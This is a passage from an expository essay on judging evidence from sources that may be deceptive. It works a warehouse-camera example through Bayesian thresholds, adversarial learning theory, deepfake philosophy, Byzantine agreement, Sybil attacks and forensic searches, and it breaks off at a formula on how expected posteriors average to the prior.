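The deception rate before looking was the same 10%. The posterior is so much lower because the forger produces such footage about ten times as often as the honest camera does, which makes the footage evidence about its own source. After seeing it, the viewer should put the chance of a forger at 53%. The general rule for this update, where Q is the probability that the deceiver would produce the footage and P the probability that an honest source would, is

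P(deceiver | footage) = eQ / (eQ + (1 − e)P)

The forger also helps the viewer on the other nights. He never shows an empty yard, so footage of an empty yard proves that the feed is genuine.

A forger can do slightly more damage by showing a lorry on every night when none left and an empty yard whenever one did. A viewer who sees a lorry should then put the probability of a departure at 45%, the lowest that any forger can cause at this deception rate. That is still more than four times the probability before seeing the footage.

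### When a source becomes worthless

At some deception rate the footage stops carrying any information about the lorry. To find that rate, let P₁ be the honest camera's distribution of footage when a lorry left and P₀ its distribution when none did. The deceiver chooses his own distributions, Q₁ and Q₀, for the same two cases. The viewer learns nothing if the overall mixture is the same in both:

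(1 − e)P₁ + eQ₁ = (1 − e)P₀ + eQ₀

Moving the deceiver's terms to one side gives

e(Q₀ − Q₁) = (1 − e)(P₁ − P₀)

The total variation distance between Q₀ and Q₁ can't exceed 1. The deceiver can therefore balance the equation only if

e / (1 − e) ≥ d(P₁, P₀)

If this condition holds, the forger can always make the feed useless by showing, in each case, the footage that the honest camera produces more often in the other case. For the honest camera the distance is 0.90 − 0.01 = 0.89, so the condition is met once e reaches about 47%. At that rate, if the forger always reverses the truth, a lorry appears on the screen 47.6% of the time whether or not one left. If e were higher, always reversing the truth would make a lorry appear more often when none had left, and a viewer who knew the forger's policy could learn from that. To keep the feed useless, the forger would have to mix in some accurate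 footage.

The threshold depends on how good the honest source is, not on the viewer's prior. A blurred camera that shows a lorry with probability 0.3 after a departure and 0.1 otherwise becomes worthless at a deception rate of 17%, and even a perfect camera becomes worthless at 50%.

The deceiver can make the footage worthless as evidence only if he knows the truth. A forger who doesn't know whether a lorry left must use the same distribution in both cases, so Q₀ − Q₁ is zero and the equation can't balance while there is any chance that the source is honest. He can still weaken the evidence, up to a limit set by the deception rate.

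The forger also has to give up looking honest. To be exactly undetectable, he can show lorries on only 9.9% of nights, which limits how many false departures he can add. The lowest posterior he can cause is (1 − e) × h, which falls to the viewer's prior of 10% only when e reaches 89%. In this example, escaping detection almost doubles the deception rate he needs to make the camera worthless. With a single honest-looking feed, a deceiver can't both show anything at all and leave no statistical trace, although people who worry about a perfect deceiver often imagine one who can do both.

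### Why more data may not help

If the forger who always reverses the truth ran a nightly feed, he would show a lorry on 90% of nights. A viewer who knew how busy the warehouse normally is would be almost sure within a week that the feed was forged. But this protection exists only if one operator controls the whole feed. If the forger gets into the system on random nights and leaves the real footage running on the others, the viewer can never classify the source as honest or forged. Each clip has the same chance of being false, however many the viewer has already seen.

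Kearns and Li's *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* analyses a learner that must infer a rule from examples, some of which may come from an adversary. Each example is honest with a fixed probability, and otherwise the adversary may supply anything. The adversary has unlimited computing power and can see the whole history of the learner's computation. For any nontrivial class of rules, no learner can guarantee an error rate of ε if the adversary supplies at least a fraction ε/(1 + ε) of the examples.

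That is the camera's threshold in another form, because e = ε/(1 + ε) is the same equation as e/(1 − e) = ε. Suppose a customs program has to learn which parcels to inspect. Two candidate rules agree except about parcels from one port, which make up 10% of honest examples. One rule is to inspect them, and the other is to let them through. Out of 110 examples, 100 are honest, including 10 correctly labeled parcels from the port. The adversary supplies the other 10, all from the same port and all with the wrong label. The program therefore receives ten port parcels marked "inspect" and ten marked "let through", whichever rule is correct. With eleven million examples, it would receive about a million of each and still couldn't determine which rule is correct.

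An adversary who supplies one example in eleven can therefore keep the program wrong about a tenth of all parcels, however long it trains. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* adds that learning takes many examples even when the adversary's share is below this limit. If the share is Δ below the limit, the program needs at least on the order of ε/Δ² examples, so halving Δ can quadruple the data required.

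Ordinary mistakes don't have this effect. If each label had the same chance of being wrong by accident, below one half, the program could eventually learn the right answers despite the errors, since correct labels would outnumber wrong ones for every kind of parcel. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) explains that many efficient learning algorithms can be adapted to reach any desired accuracy under such random errors. When an adversary chooses the errors, the learner's error rate essentially can't fall below the error rate of the data. A source that deceives 10% of the time is therefore much worse for a learner than one that makes accidental errors 10% of the time, because the deceiver can concentrate all his false examples on one question.

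Statisticians use a similar assumption for measurements. In the contamination model that Peter Huber introduced in the 1960s, each observation comes from the true distribution with probability 1 − e and from an arbitrary one with probability e. Suppose lorry departure times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one hour, and a forger replaces one time stamp in ten. If he always makes the false ones very late, the average can move a long way, but the median, which has half the recorded departures on either side, moves by only about 8 minutes. Collecting more time stamps doesn't reduce this shift. With 10,000 of them, chance accounts for less than a minute of error in the median, but the forger still moves it by about 8 minutes.

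No other method of estimation is guaranteed to remove them. If two warehouses have typical departure times 17 minutes apart, the distance between their honest distributions is 0.11, or 0.1/0.9, so the forger can make their records identical. Any estimate from those records must then be wrong by at least 8 minutes for one of the warehouses.

More data from a partly corrupted source reduces the uncertainty due to chance but not the uncertainty due to deception. A viewer who has watched 10,000 clips may feel very confident, but the margin of error, including possible deception, is nearly as wide as it was after the first 1,000. Narrowing it further requires evidence from outside the source, such as a few records that the forger couldn't alter.

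### Reports of something incredible

In the warehouse example, a departure and a forger were equally likely beforehand. The result is very different if the event is much less likely than a deception. The physicist E. T. Jaynes worked through such a case in his probability textbook, using a published report of a telepathy experiment.

Jaynes, in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, takes the figures from a 1954 book by Soal and Bateman. Gloria Stewart tried to guess cards, with a one in five chance of being right each time. In 37,100 trials, chance would give about 7,420 correct guesses, with a standard deviation of 77. She reportedly made 9,410. That is a success rate of only 25.4% in place of 20%, but it lies 25.8 standard deviations above expectation. If the sole alternative to chance is that she had a telepathic ability of just this strength, the likelihood ratio in favour of telepathy is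 about 10¹³⁶. (A standard shortcut, the normal approximation, would have exaggerated even this by more than eight orders of magnitude.)

Such a ratio would outweigh any reasonable prior against telepathy. Jaynes put the prior probability of telepathy at about one in ten billion, and the calculation would still have left him practically certain that Mrs Stewart was telepathic. He was not convinced, and argued that the calculation had left out some hypotheses. Someone might have made mistakes in the records, Mrs Stewart might have had a small mirror that the experimenters didn't notice, or the experimenters might have omitted her bad days or invented the whole thing. He calls all of these "deception", including the honest mistakes, because for his purpose it makes no difference whether anyone meant to mislead.

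Each of these hypotheses could account for 9,410 hits about as well as telepathy could. If so, the experiment leaves their probabilities relative to telepathy unchanged. Telepathy becomes credible only if its prior is higher than the combined prior of every kind of deception. The next table uses Jaynes's prior for telepathy and an invented prior of one in a thousand for deception, and assumes that both hypotheses fit the data equally well.

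| How many times better than chance telepathy explains the data | Chance | Deception | Telepathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data yet | 99.9% | 0.1% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 100 | 91% | 9% | 1 in 110 million |
| 100,000 | 1% | 99% | 1 in 10 million |
| 10¹³⁶ | practically 0 | practically 100% | 1 in 10 million |

The better Mrs Stewart's results, the more certain the reader should become of deception. The results also make telepathy a thousand times more probable than it was, but no further success at guessing cards under the same conditions could raise its probability above one in ten million.

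This is consistent with the rule that an exactly undetectable deceiver can move the posterior by no more than e, because Jaynes's deceivers are not exactly undetectable. If the rule applied to them, a deception rate of one in a thousand would leave the reader 99.9% confident of telepathy. Exactly undetectable deceivers would report miraculous scores as rarely as honest experimenters do, perhaps once in billions of experiments. Jaynes's deceivers can produce such a score whenever they like, so the score is evidence of deception. The same limit applies to any forger. A film of a flying saucer may be perfect in every frame, but if forgers make such films more often than honest people film saucers, the subject of the film is evidence of forgery.

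Readers who reason this way will sometimes reject the truth. Jaynes points out that educated people in Laplace's youth dismissed reports of stones falling from the sky, until a fall at L'Aigle in 1803 left fragments that French scientists could examine. He and a colleague, G. L. Bretthorst, also met disbelief when they found a way to extract frequencies from noisy signals with a resolution orders of magnitude better than the usual method. He thought people would have believed a claim of a 50% improvement at once, but others found it more likely that the two were charlatans. They overcame this by publishing many worked analyses and giving away their programs, so that doubters could try the method on their own data.

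More impressive results would not have persuaded the doubters, because a charlatan could have claimed those too. The free programs worked because deception could not easily explain what the doubters then saw. In Mrs Stewart's case, Jaynes cites later investigations by Hansel and Kurtz as further evidence of deception. He also warns that his analysis naively treats the guesses as independent, although he doesn't think a better model would change the conclusion.

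The conclusion holds only if the prior for deception is well above the prior for the event, and for most reports it isn't. A lorry leaves this warehouse one night in ten, so a viewer who treated footage of one as Jaynes treated Mrs Stewart's scores would discard good evidence.

### Whether deepfakes make video worthless

Philosophers have argued about a real version of the warehouse problem since deepfakes became common. In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, Fallis follows the philosopher Brian Skyrms in measuring the information in a video by its likelihood ratio. Fallis claims that deepfakes reduce this information, and we can calculate the reduction in the warehouse example, where a 10% chance of forgery reduced the ratio from 90 to 43, or to about 8 if the forger always shows a lorry.

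A forger doesn't always lower the ratio. One who passes on genuine footage while waiting for a better opportunity leaves it at 90. But people mostly make deepfakes to show things that didn't happen, which raises the probability of seeing the video when the event didn't occur. Fallis's critics largely agree with him about this but dispute the size of the loss.

Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, illustrate his argument with a video of a politician committing a crime, which has a 90% chance of being true before deepfakes and a 50% chance afterwards. A viewer who ends at 50% may still have learned a great deal. If the prior probability that the politician committed the crime was 1%, reaching 90% takes a likelihood ratio of 891, and reaching 50% takes a ratio of 99. Deepfakes have cut the ratio to a ninth of what it was, but the video is still stronger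 evidence than the honest warehouse camera provides.

Atencia-Linares and Artiga's own case against Fallis draws on biology. They give several reasons why many animal signals remain reliable even though other animals can fake them. Sender and receiver may want the same outcome, as hungry chicks and their parents do. The signal may be physically hard to fake. For example, when two funnel-web spiders compete for a web, each shakes it, and the vibrations reveal which is heavier. A false signal may use more of the sender's resources than an honest one, and other animals may punish cheats. They argue that photographs are reliable for similar reasons. Most people who take pictures want an accurate record, cameras work largely automatically, a convincing fake takes extra skill and effort, and newspapers dismiss photographers who fabricate.

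All of these are reasons to expect a low deception rate, so they affect the value of e but not Fallis's account of what e does to evidence. In 2022, Atencia-Linares and Artiga could say that a good deepfake needed a graphics processor, editing skill and plenty of footage of the target, but text-to-video systems can now produce a realistic clip from a typed description. They had conceded that photographs and videos might lose their value if honest and false images became equally easy to make. The difficulty of faking a video now gives much less protection, so more depends on shared interests and punishment, which do little to restrain an anonymous forger with a political motive.

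One of their two further arguments is that deepfakes depend on trust in video, just as a harmless snake benefits from venomous-looking bands only while predators fear them. If fakes became too common, nobody would believe them or bother to make them. This suggests that faking has a natural limit, but the limit might leave video much less reliable than it is now. The limit also doesn't restrain a propagandist who would be content for people to stop believing any video.

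The other argument is that trusting video may be worthwhile even when most of it is fake, if believing a fake does little harm and ignoring a genuine image does a lot. Atencia-Linares and Artiga imagine a world in which most fakes are funny videos of cats. Similarly, an insect looking for pollen can do well even if it visits many empty flowers. If the gain from a full flower is ten times the loss from a wasted visit, visiting is worthwhile whenever the chance of pollen exceeds one in eleven. That is a sound reason to keep acting on a weak signal, but it doesn't make the signal more informative. Atencia-Linares and Artiga acknowledge the difference by distinguishing Fallis's narrow sense of "reliable" from a broader one that takes the consequences of mistakes into account.

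Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, disputes the philosopher Regina Rini's claim that deepfakes turn video into just another kind of testimony. In Rini's view, watching a video used to be a way of perceiving an event for oneself, so people could use video to check testimony. Once deepfakes are possible, viewers have to trust whoever made the video. Habgood-Coote replies that viewers always depended on everyone who makes, edits and distributes recordings, and on the rules those people follow. Deepfakes are one more way to break those rules. They make video less trustworthy but don't change what kind of evidence it is.

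He supports this largely with the history of photography. In 1871 the photographer Eugène Appert made composite pictures of atrocities by the Paris Commune, using hired actors and pasted heads, and sold them as genuine photographs. In 1898 film-makers used toy boats to represent naval battles in the Spanish-American War. That year, an editor of a photography magazine wrote that "Everybody 'fakes'". American newspapers later became more trustworthy because of a change in professional norms, not because of the camera. Reporters and then press photographers came to see themselves as professionals committed to facts, and began to use "fake" as an insult.

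A change in professional habits lowered e in the mixture formula, even though faking a photograph was still as possible as before. This is good evidence that the deception rate depends on more than technology. The history is a less convincing reason to be calm about the future. Habgood-Coote argues that because manipulation has long been widespread, anyone who thinks deepfakes are ruinous must also distrust recordings in general. But the threshold calculation shows that the amount of manipulation matters. A source can remain useful at a deception rate of 10% and become worthless at 47%, so a person could consistently accept old newspaper photographs and reject anonymous video today.

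Viewers can use different deception rates for different sources of video. Harris holds that the weight of a video depends on where it appears and who vouches for it, just as the weight of testimony depends on the witness. A reputable broadcaster's footage is strong evidence, while the same footage from an anonymous account may be weak evidence however realistic it looks. In the warehouse example, suppose that any forger would always show a lorry. If the clip comes from a channel with a deception rate of 1%, the viewer should be 83% confident that a lorry left. If the channel's rate is 50%, the viewer should be only 17% confident.

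Harris adds that video was never fully reliable evidence on its own. People have long misled others with "cheap fakes", Britt Paris and Joan Donovan's term for simple tricks such as changing the speed of a clip, using a lookalike or lying about where it was filmed. When he wrote, most visual misinformation was of this kind. An estimate of e that counts only synthetic video is therefore too low, and software that detects synthetic images would miss a genuine clip with a false caption.

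Viewers who rely on channels have to know something about them. Fallis observes in *Seeing is not believing* that people have limited time and energy, and need some sources they can trust without much checking. Video has been the next best thing to being present. If its value now depends on a judgement about each publisher, viewers can still get information from it, but with more work. Harris recognises that people can also trust too little or too much. Some rejected the footage of the first Moon landing even though trusted broadcasters carried it, and audiences who trust the wrong source may overlook obvious signs of manipulation.

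Looking harder at the picture is a poor substitute for knowing the channel. If someone can't tell deepfakes from real videos, like the viewers described in *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, the absence of visible flaws shouldn't change their estimate of the deception rate. The video's subject may still change it, since a forger has more reason to show a minister taking a bribe than one opening a school. Overconfidence in spotting fakes can lead to large errors. Suppose the warehouse viewer believes that they would notice nine fakes out of ten, sees nothing wrong and lowers e from 10% to about 1%. If the forger always shows a lorry, the viewer will be 83% confident of a departure when they should be 48% confident.

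## Combining sources that one deceiver might control

Suppose someone who doubts one camera checks those of several neighbours, which point at the warehouse gate. Each is as accurate as the honest camera described earlier, showing 90% of real departures and a false one on 1% of quiet nights. The cameras err independently if, for anyone who already knows whether a lorry left, one camera's picture gives no further information about what the others will show. In that case their likelihood ratios multiply, so two cameras that both show a lorry leaving have a combined ratio of 90 × 90 = 8,100, and three have a ratio of 729,000.

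Adding cameras also helps against deceivers who act separately. Suppose each camera has a 10% chance of belonging to a forger who always shows a lorry. One camera showing a lorry gives a likelihood ratio of about 8, but three give a ratio of about 580, because three separate forgers are unlikely. Suppose instead that a single forger runs either all three cameras or none of them, again with a 10% chance. Three cameras showing a lorry then give a ratio of 7.6, slightly less than one camera alone. Each camera has the same deception rate in both cases, so a viewer who knows only that rate can't tell whether the ratio for three cameras is 580 or 7.6.

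### The ceiling on agreement

Common control is the situation in which one deceiver runs several sources that look independent. Let c be the probability, before anyone looks, that one deceiver runs all the cameras and makes them all show a lorry whatever the truth. Otherwise the cameras are honest and independent. If n cameras all show a lorry, then

combined ratio = [c + (1 − c) × 0.9ⁿ] / [c + (1 − c) × 0.01ⁿ]

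The top line is a probability, so it can't exceed 1. The bottom line can't fall below c, because the deceiver produces this agreement even on nights when no lorry leaves. The ratio therefore can't exceed 1/c, no matter how many cameras there are or how good they are. The table uses c = 0.01 and the viewer's usual 10% prior for a departure.

| Cameras, all showing a lorry | Ratio if they are certainly independent | Ratio with a 1% chance of common control | Probability that a lorry left | Probability of common control |
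|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 45 | 83% | 9% |
| 2 | 8,100 | 80 | 90% | 11% |
| 3 | 729,000 | 73 | 89% | 12% |
| 10 | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 36 | 80% | 22% |
| 20 | 10³⁹ | 13 | 59% | 45% |

The ceiling here is 100, and a single camera known to be honest has a ratio of 90. So if there is a 1% chance that one deceiver controls all the cameras, their agreement is only slightly stronger evidence than the report of one honest camera, however many cameras agree.

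The ratio falls after the second camera because honest cameras sometimes miss a lorry. Twenty honest cameras would all record the same departure only 12% of the time, whereas the deceiver makes all twenty show it every time. If nineteen cameras showed a lorry and one showed an empty yard, the evidence for a departure would be far stronger, because this deceiver never leaves a screen empty.

A cleverer deceiver would leave one or two screens empty. If he copied exactly the pattern of hits and misses that honest cameras produce after a real departure, the ratio for a typical pattern from many cameras would stay just below 100. A viewer can therefore count on the ratio falling only if the deceiver is careless, but the ceiling on the ratio applies either way.

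The fall also depends on how honest cameras fail, because unanimity is suspicious only when you would expect honest sources to disagree. If all their misses came from fog that blinded every camera at once, twenty honest cameras would all report the lorry as often as a single one does, and the ratio for unanimous reports would be about 90.

### Witnesses who agree too well

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) found the same rise and fall in a model of police identity parades, where a witness tries to pick the culprit out of a line of six people. In the experiments used for the model, 52% of witnesses picked the culprit when he was present. When he was absent, 80% picked somebody anyway, so about 13% of all witnesses would pick the innocent suspect if they chose at random. The model assumes that 1% of parades are biased, perhaps because only the suspect fits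 the description, and that each witness at a biased parade has a 90% chance of picking the suspect whether or not he is guilty.

If the prior probability of guilt is 50%, it rises in their model to 79% after one identification, 91% after two and 94% after three, then falls to 92% after four and 59% after ten. No number of unanimous witnesses brings it to 95%. Even if only one parade in 10,000 is biased, ten witnesses who agree are weaker evidence than three.

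Gunn and colleagues suggest that this gives a sound basis to an ancient rule of Jewish law. The Sanhedrin, a court that tried ordinary capital cases with 23 judges, acquitted a defendant if all the judges found him guilty. Gunn and colleagues acknowledge that judges who discuss a case don't vote independently, which makes the exact figures for this example unreliable. A deceiver who knows the rule can also evade it easily by arranging for one judge to dissent.

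Nobody in these examples has to be lying. Gunn and colleagues also consider a computer test for prime numbers that has at most a one in four chance of accepting a number that isn't prime. Repeating the test 64 times should reduce that chance to at most 2⁻¹²⁸. But a memory error can make the program accept every number, and they estimate the chance of such an error at about 3 in 10 trillion after a month of running. Repetition can't reduce the risk below that figure, because a program with the error gives the same wrong answer each time.

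Sources can also share a weakness because they rely on the same evidence. The Condorcet jury theorem says that if jurors vote independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority of a large enough jury is almost certainly right. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) point out that real jurors all see one body of evidence. Suppose the defendant is guilty and the first ten jurors wrongly vote to acquit. Someone who knew this would expect the eleventh to acquit too, because the evidence is probably misleading. As the jury grows, the chance that the majority is right approaches the probability that the evidence points to the truth, rather than certainty.

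Twenty news sites that describe the warehouse video are in the jurors' position. Their agreement may show that the video contains a lorry, but it can't make the video more reliable. The viewer should treat the sites as twenty readings of one source, even if every journalist is honest and none of them have spoken to each other.

### Agreeing when some of the group are traitors

A group that suspects a few of its members are lying might compare notes to find the truth. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) shows when this is enough for the honest members even to agree with one another. In the problem, a commander sends an order to his lieutenants, and some of the group, possibly including the commander, may be traitors. The loyal lieutenants must all follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. The group can communicate only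 by messenger.

No method achieves this with three generals if one may be a traitor and messages are unsigned. The proof compares two situations from the point of view of the first lieutenant:

1. The commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack. The second lieutenant is a traitor and claims that his order was to retreat. The first lieutenant must attack, because a loyal commander told him to.
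2. The commander is the traitor. He tells the first lieutenant to attack and the second to retreat. The second lieutenant honestly reports that his order was to retreat.

The first lieutenant receives the same two messages in both situations: "attack" from the commander and "he told me to retreat" from his colleague. He can't tell which situation he is in, so he must attack in both. By the same argument, the second lieutenant must always obey a commander who tells him to retreat. So in the second situation, one loyal lieutenant attacks and the other retreats. Further messages don't help if the traitor keeps to his story.

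A fourth general solves the problem for one traitor. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant passes on what he received to the other two, and each then follows the majority of the three orders he has heard. If one lieutenant is a traitor, each loyal lieutenant still has two true copies of the order. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and pass on their orders accurately, so they end up with the same three orders and make the same choice. (If there is no majority, they retreat.)

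In general, coping with m traitors requires at least 3m + 1 generals. Suppose six generals could cope with two traitors among them. Three generals could then each play two of the six parts. One traitor among the three would control only two parts, so the method for six would let three generals cope with one traitor, which is impossible. The same argument rules out any group of 3m or fewer.

Signatures remove this limit if nobody can forge those of loyal generals. The commander signs each order, and the lieutenants show one another the signed copies. A treacherous lieutenant can no longer invent an order to retreat. If a treacherous commander signs conflicting orders, both lieutenants see them, know that he is the traitor and follow a rule they agreed beforehand, such as retreating. With enough rounds of signing and passing on orders, this works for any number of traitors, even if they can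 forge one another's signatures.

The loyal generals reach agreement, but they may agree on something false. Lamport and colleagues, who wrote about generals in order to design reliable computers, note that several computers can agree on what a broken radar reported even though the data is meaningless. Their method makes the computers use the same reading but can't make the reading correct. Likewise, if the owner of a warehouse camera signs his footage, nobody can alter it on the way and he can't send different versions to different neighbours without exposing himself, but he can still sign forged footage.

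### Counting people who may not exist

The 3m + 1 rule is useful only if you can count the participants. In the generals problem, everyone knows who sent each message, but on an open network one person can pose as a thousand. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* calls this a Sybil attack and considers how a computer could tell whether two unfamiliar identities belong to different machines when no trusted authority vouches for them. The only direct evidence is that together they perform a task that one machine could not.

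A website could, for example, ask every account to solve a puzzle that takes a lot of computing but is easy to check. An attacker whose computer is fifty times as powerful as the weakest one the site accepts can still pass as fifty people. The site must set all the puzzles at once. If it tests the accounts one after another, the attacker can reuse his computer for each and pass as any number of people.

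Requiring established members to vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem either. If three recommendations are enough for admission, an attacker who gets three false identities accepted can use them to admit as many more as he likes. A viewer who reads a thousand comments claiming to have seen the lorry has the same problem, because one person may have written most of them, including the ones that support each other.

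### Learning from data that are mostly false

A source that provides mostly false information is useless for many yes-or-no questions, but it can still help answer questions with more possible answers. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) studied data in which only a fraction α is genuine. The rest may be anything, including data from an adversary who has seen the genuine part.

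Suppose the viewer has a list of departure times, of which only 20% are genuine. The genuine ones cluster around 2 a.m. The forger adds four more clusters of the same size and shape, around 10 p.m., midnight, 4 a.m. and 6 a.m. No calculation can identify the true cluster from the list alone. Even if half the data were genuine, a forger could copy that half exactly and shift the copy by a few hours.

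The viewer can still narrow the answer to five candidate times, because the data can't contain many clusters as large as the genuine one. If the forger instead puts his false records close to 2 a.m., he can move that candidate only a little. Charikar and colleagues prove that in such problems, where a fraction α of the data is genuine and not too spread out, an efficient method can produce a list of roughly 1/α candidates, at least one of which is close to the truth. The guaranteed accuracy gets worse as α falls. If at least 51% of the data are genuine, one candidate is enough.

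The viewer can then use a little trusted data to choose from the list. If the viewer has personally seen one lorry leave at ten past two, the 2 a.m. cluster is the obvious choice. Where the candidates are harder to tell apart, the number of trusted records needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Five trusted records may be plenty for choosing among five patterns already drawn from the untrusted data, even though they would be a poor basis for estimating a complicated pattern from scratch.

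A list of two candidate answers to a single yes-or-no question gives no information. Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, show that the answers to many such questions can still be informative together if each source answers several of them. In their model, each rater judges a random set of ten items as good or bad, and the honest raters make no mistakes. If more than 1 in 1,024 raters are honest, and the learner also knows the true values of a few items, the learner can recover nearly all the others.

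The threshold comes from the 1,024 possible sets of answers to ten yes-or-no questions. For any ten items, the honest raters all give the true set, so it makes up more than 1/1,024 of the answers. Some other set must then make up less than 1/1,024, so the learner can rule it out. Repeating this for every group of ten items leaves few substantially different possibilities. In the simplest case, the data might show only that all the items have the same value, and one trusted value would then determine the rest.

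At or below the threshold, the dishonest raters can make every set of answers equally common, so the data contain no information. Above it, the method still needs more than n¹⁰ raters for n items, or more than 10²⁰ for a hundred items. Meister and Valiant therefore show what is possible in principle more than what anyone could do with real reviews.

Both results require some of the untrusted data to be genuine. If the forger has replaced every untrusted record, all the candidates may be false, and a few trusted records can't recover the lost information. The forger must also be unable to alter the trusted records. If he can change the one departure time that the viewer relies on, he can choose which of the five clusters the viewer accepts.

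### Choosing the next source

Before counting how many sources agree, the viewer should estimate how likely it is that one person controls them. This means finding out who installed the cameras, who can log in to them, where the footage is stored and whether several reports come from one original. Past errors can also show whether the cameras are independent. If two cameras each miss a tenth of departures independently, they should both miss about ten in every thousand. If they both miss many more than that, their errors have a common cause, though it may be fog rather than a deceiver. A history without excess shared misses is less informative, because a deceiver may wait to interfere until an important night.

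Finding out who controls the cameras can help more than adding cameras. With three cameras in agreement, lowering c from 1% to 0.1% raises the combined ratio from 73 to about 730, while adding cameras with c still at 1% could never raise it above 100. But a total deceiver would also supply the ownership records and access logs, so the viewer can't use them to show that he doesn't exist. The viewer has to set the probability of total deception in some other way. If it is one in a million, the same formula limits the combined ratio for all the evidence to a million, which is high enough for most questions about lorries.

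The next source should be one that a deceiver would find hard to fake, even if it is less accurate than another camera. Suppose a count of the warehouse stock is right 95% of the time about whether a load has gone. Its likelihood ratio is only 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. But if anyone who might control the cameras can't affect the count, adding it to three cameras raises the combined ratio from 73 to about 1,390. Adding a fourth camera instead, with its own ratio of 90, would lower the combined ratio to 66.

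*Phantom Evidence* (2026) argues that generative AI breaks the connection between looking convincing and being true in scientific claims, because its makers optimise it to produce plausible output. A polished report used to be some evidence that someone had done the work it described. Readers now have more reason to ask for something that still requires doing the work, such as the physical sample or the missing stock.

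Evidence that is hard to produce helps only if it is harder to produce when the claim is false. A fee that everybody pays, honest or not, mainly keeps out the poor. The evidence must also be hard for this particular deceiver to fake, as Douceur's attacker with the powerful computer illustrates. Descartes's demon can make false tyre marks and an empty shelf as easily as a false picture, so no evidence is hard for it to fake.

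Questions that the deceiver didn't expect can expose a story that several people have rehearsed. In the biblical story of Susanna, two elders claim to have seen her with a lover under a tree. Daniel asks them separately what kind of tree it was, and they give different answers. Agreement on such a detail can be strong evidence that the story is true. *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (2014) shows that agreement on incidental details is an exception to some results in probability theory, which appear to show that two independent testimonies can't jointly support a claim if neither supports it alone.

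Suppose three guards say that a lorry left, and there is a 1% chance that someone has coached them to say so. The viewer separates them and asks what colour the cab was. If coached guards each had to pick one of ten colours at random, all three would match one time in a hundred. If the guards agree, the ceiling on the likelihood ratio therefore rises from 100 to 10,000. The question needs many plausible answers and no obvious favourite, because three liars may all guess white.

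This works only if the deceiver can't coordinate the answers after hearing the question. One person who generates all the camera feeds live can give every lorry a green cab as soon as somebody asks about the colour. The viewer could roll dice and have a friend hold up the result at the gate, which would catch a deceiver who had only prepared recordings or couldn't see the friend. It wouldn't catch a deceiver who controls everything, because that deceiver can see the result, and may have chosen it, and can then show it in the feeds.

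Finally, the viewer should protect at least one channel that the suspected deceiver can't reach, such as a friend with a key to the warehouse or a record whose signature the viewer can check, and use it for what the other sources can't settle. The channel can be narrow, because a few trusted records may be enough to choose between candidates. Choosing which facts to check at random, after the other sources have reported, helps because a forger then can't know which facts to report truthfully.

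Such a channel is often hard to set up. Trusted certification is the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks completely, according to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, but an authority has to make sure that each person gets only one identity, which in practice takes a manual or in-person check. The authority must also discover and cancel lost or stolen identities. The more the viewer relies on one channel, the more a deceiver gains by corrupting it, so the viewer should not assume that a channel is still safe because it was safe last year. If the deception is total, the viewer has no safe channel, since the friend with the key is part of what the deceiver shows him.

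## What to conclude when a search finds no deception

Suppose the viewer of the warehouse footage hires an examiner to check it for forgery. Before the check, three hypotheses are equally likely: the footage is genuine, a clumsy forger faked it, or a perfect forger faked it. The examiner always detects the clumsy forger's work, never detects the perfect forger's, and never mistakes genuine footage for a forgery.

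| Who runs the feed | Before the search | If she finds signs of forgery | If she finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest camera | 1/3 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Clumsy forger | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| Perfect forger | 1/3 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Either forger | 2/3 | 1 | 1/2 |

Her search finds nothing, which rules out the clumsy forger. The probability of a perfect forger rises from 1/3 to 1/2, but the probability of any deception falls from 2/3 to 1/2. She can therefore be right both to worry more about a perfect forger and to trust the feed more than she did before.

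The search was certain to find nothing whether the footage was genuine or the work of a perfect forger, so finding nothing raises the probability of both by the same factor. The odds between them don't change, and a viewer who thought a perfect forger far-fetched before the search should still think so.

The expected loss can rise after a search finds no deception, even though deception has become less likely. If a clumsy forger would cost the viewer £1,000 and a perfect one £10,000, the expected loss is about £3,700 before the search and £5,000 after it. In this example, the expected loss rises whenever the perfect forger would cost the viewer more than twice as much as the clumsy one.

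### Searches that catch some deceivers

Most searches catch some deceivers and miss others. Let s be the detection rate, meaning the probability that the search finds signs of deception if there is a deceiver, and let f be the probability that it raises a false alarm about an honest source. If the search finds nothing, then

odds of deception afterwards = odds beforehand × (1 − s) / (1 − f)

In the example above, half the forgers were clumsy, so s was 1/2, f was zero, and finding nothing turned odds of 2 to 1 into even odds. Suppose instead that a viewer initially puts the probability of a forger at 10%, and that an examiner catches 80% of forgeries and wrongly flags 5% of accurate cameras. The probability of a forger falls to 2.3% if the examiner finds nothing and rises to 64% if she reports signs of forgery.

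A second search helps only if her mistakes are due to chance. If she misses one forgery in five because she is sometimes tired, a second clean result reduces the probability of forgery to about 0.5%. If she misses them because one forger in five uses a method she doesn't know, repeating the search gives the same result, and the probability stays at 2.3%.

The viewer may not know her detection rate. Suppose that she never raises a false alarm, and that her detection rate is equally likely to be 90% or 10%. For one search she can use the average, 50%, and a clean result lowers the probability of a forger from 10% to 5.3%. But if there is a forger, his escape suggests that her detection rate is 10%. Her chance of catching him on a second search is therefore only 18%, and a second clean result lowers the probability of a forger only to 4.4%.

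### Why both results can't raise suspicion

Before the examiner starts, the viewer can work out what each result would do to their belief. Weighted by how likely the results are, the posteriors must average to the prior:

P(deception) = P(signs) × P(deception | signs) + P(no signs) × P(deception | no signs)

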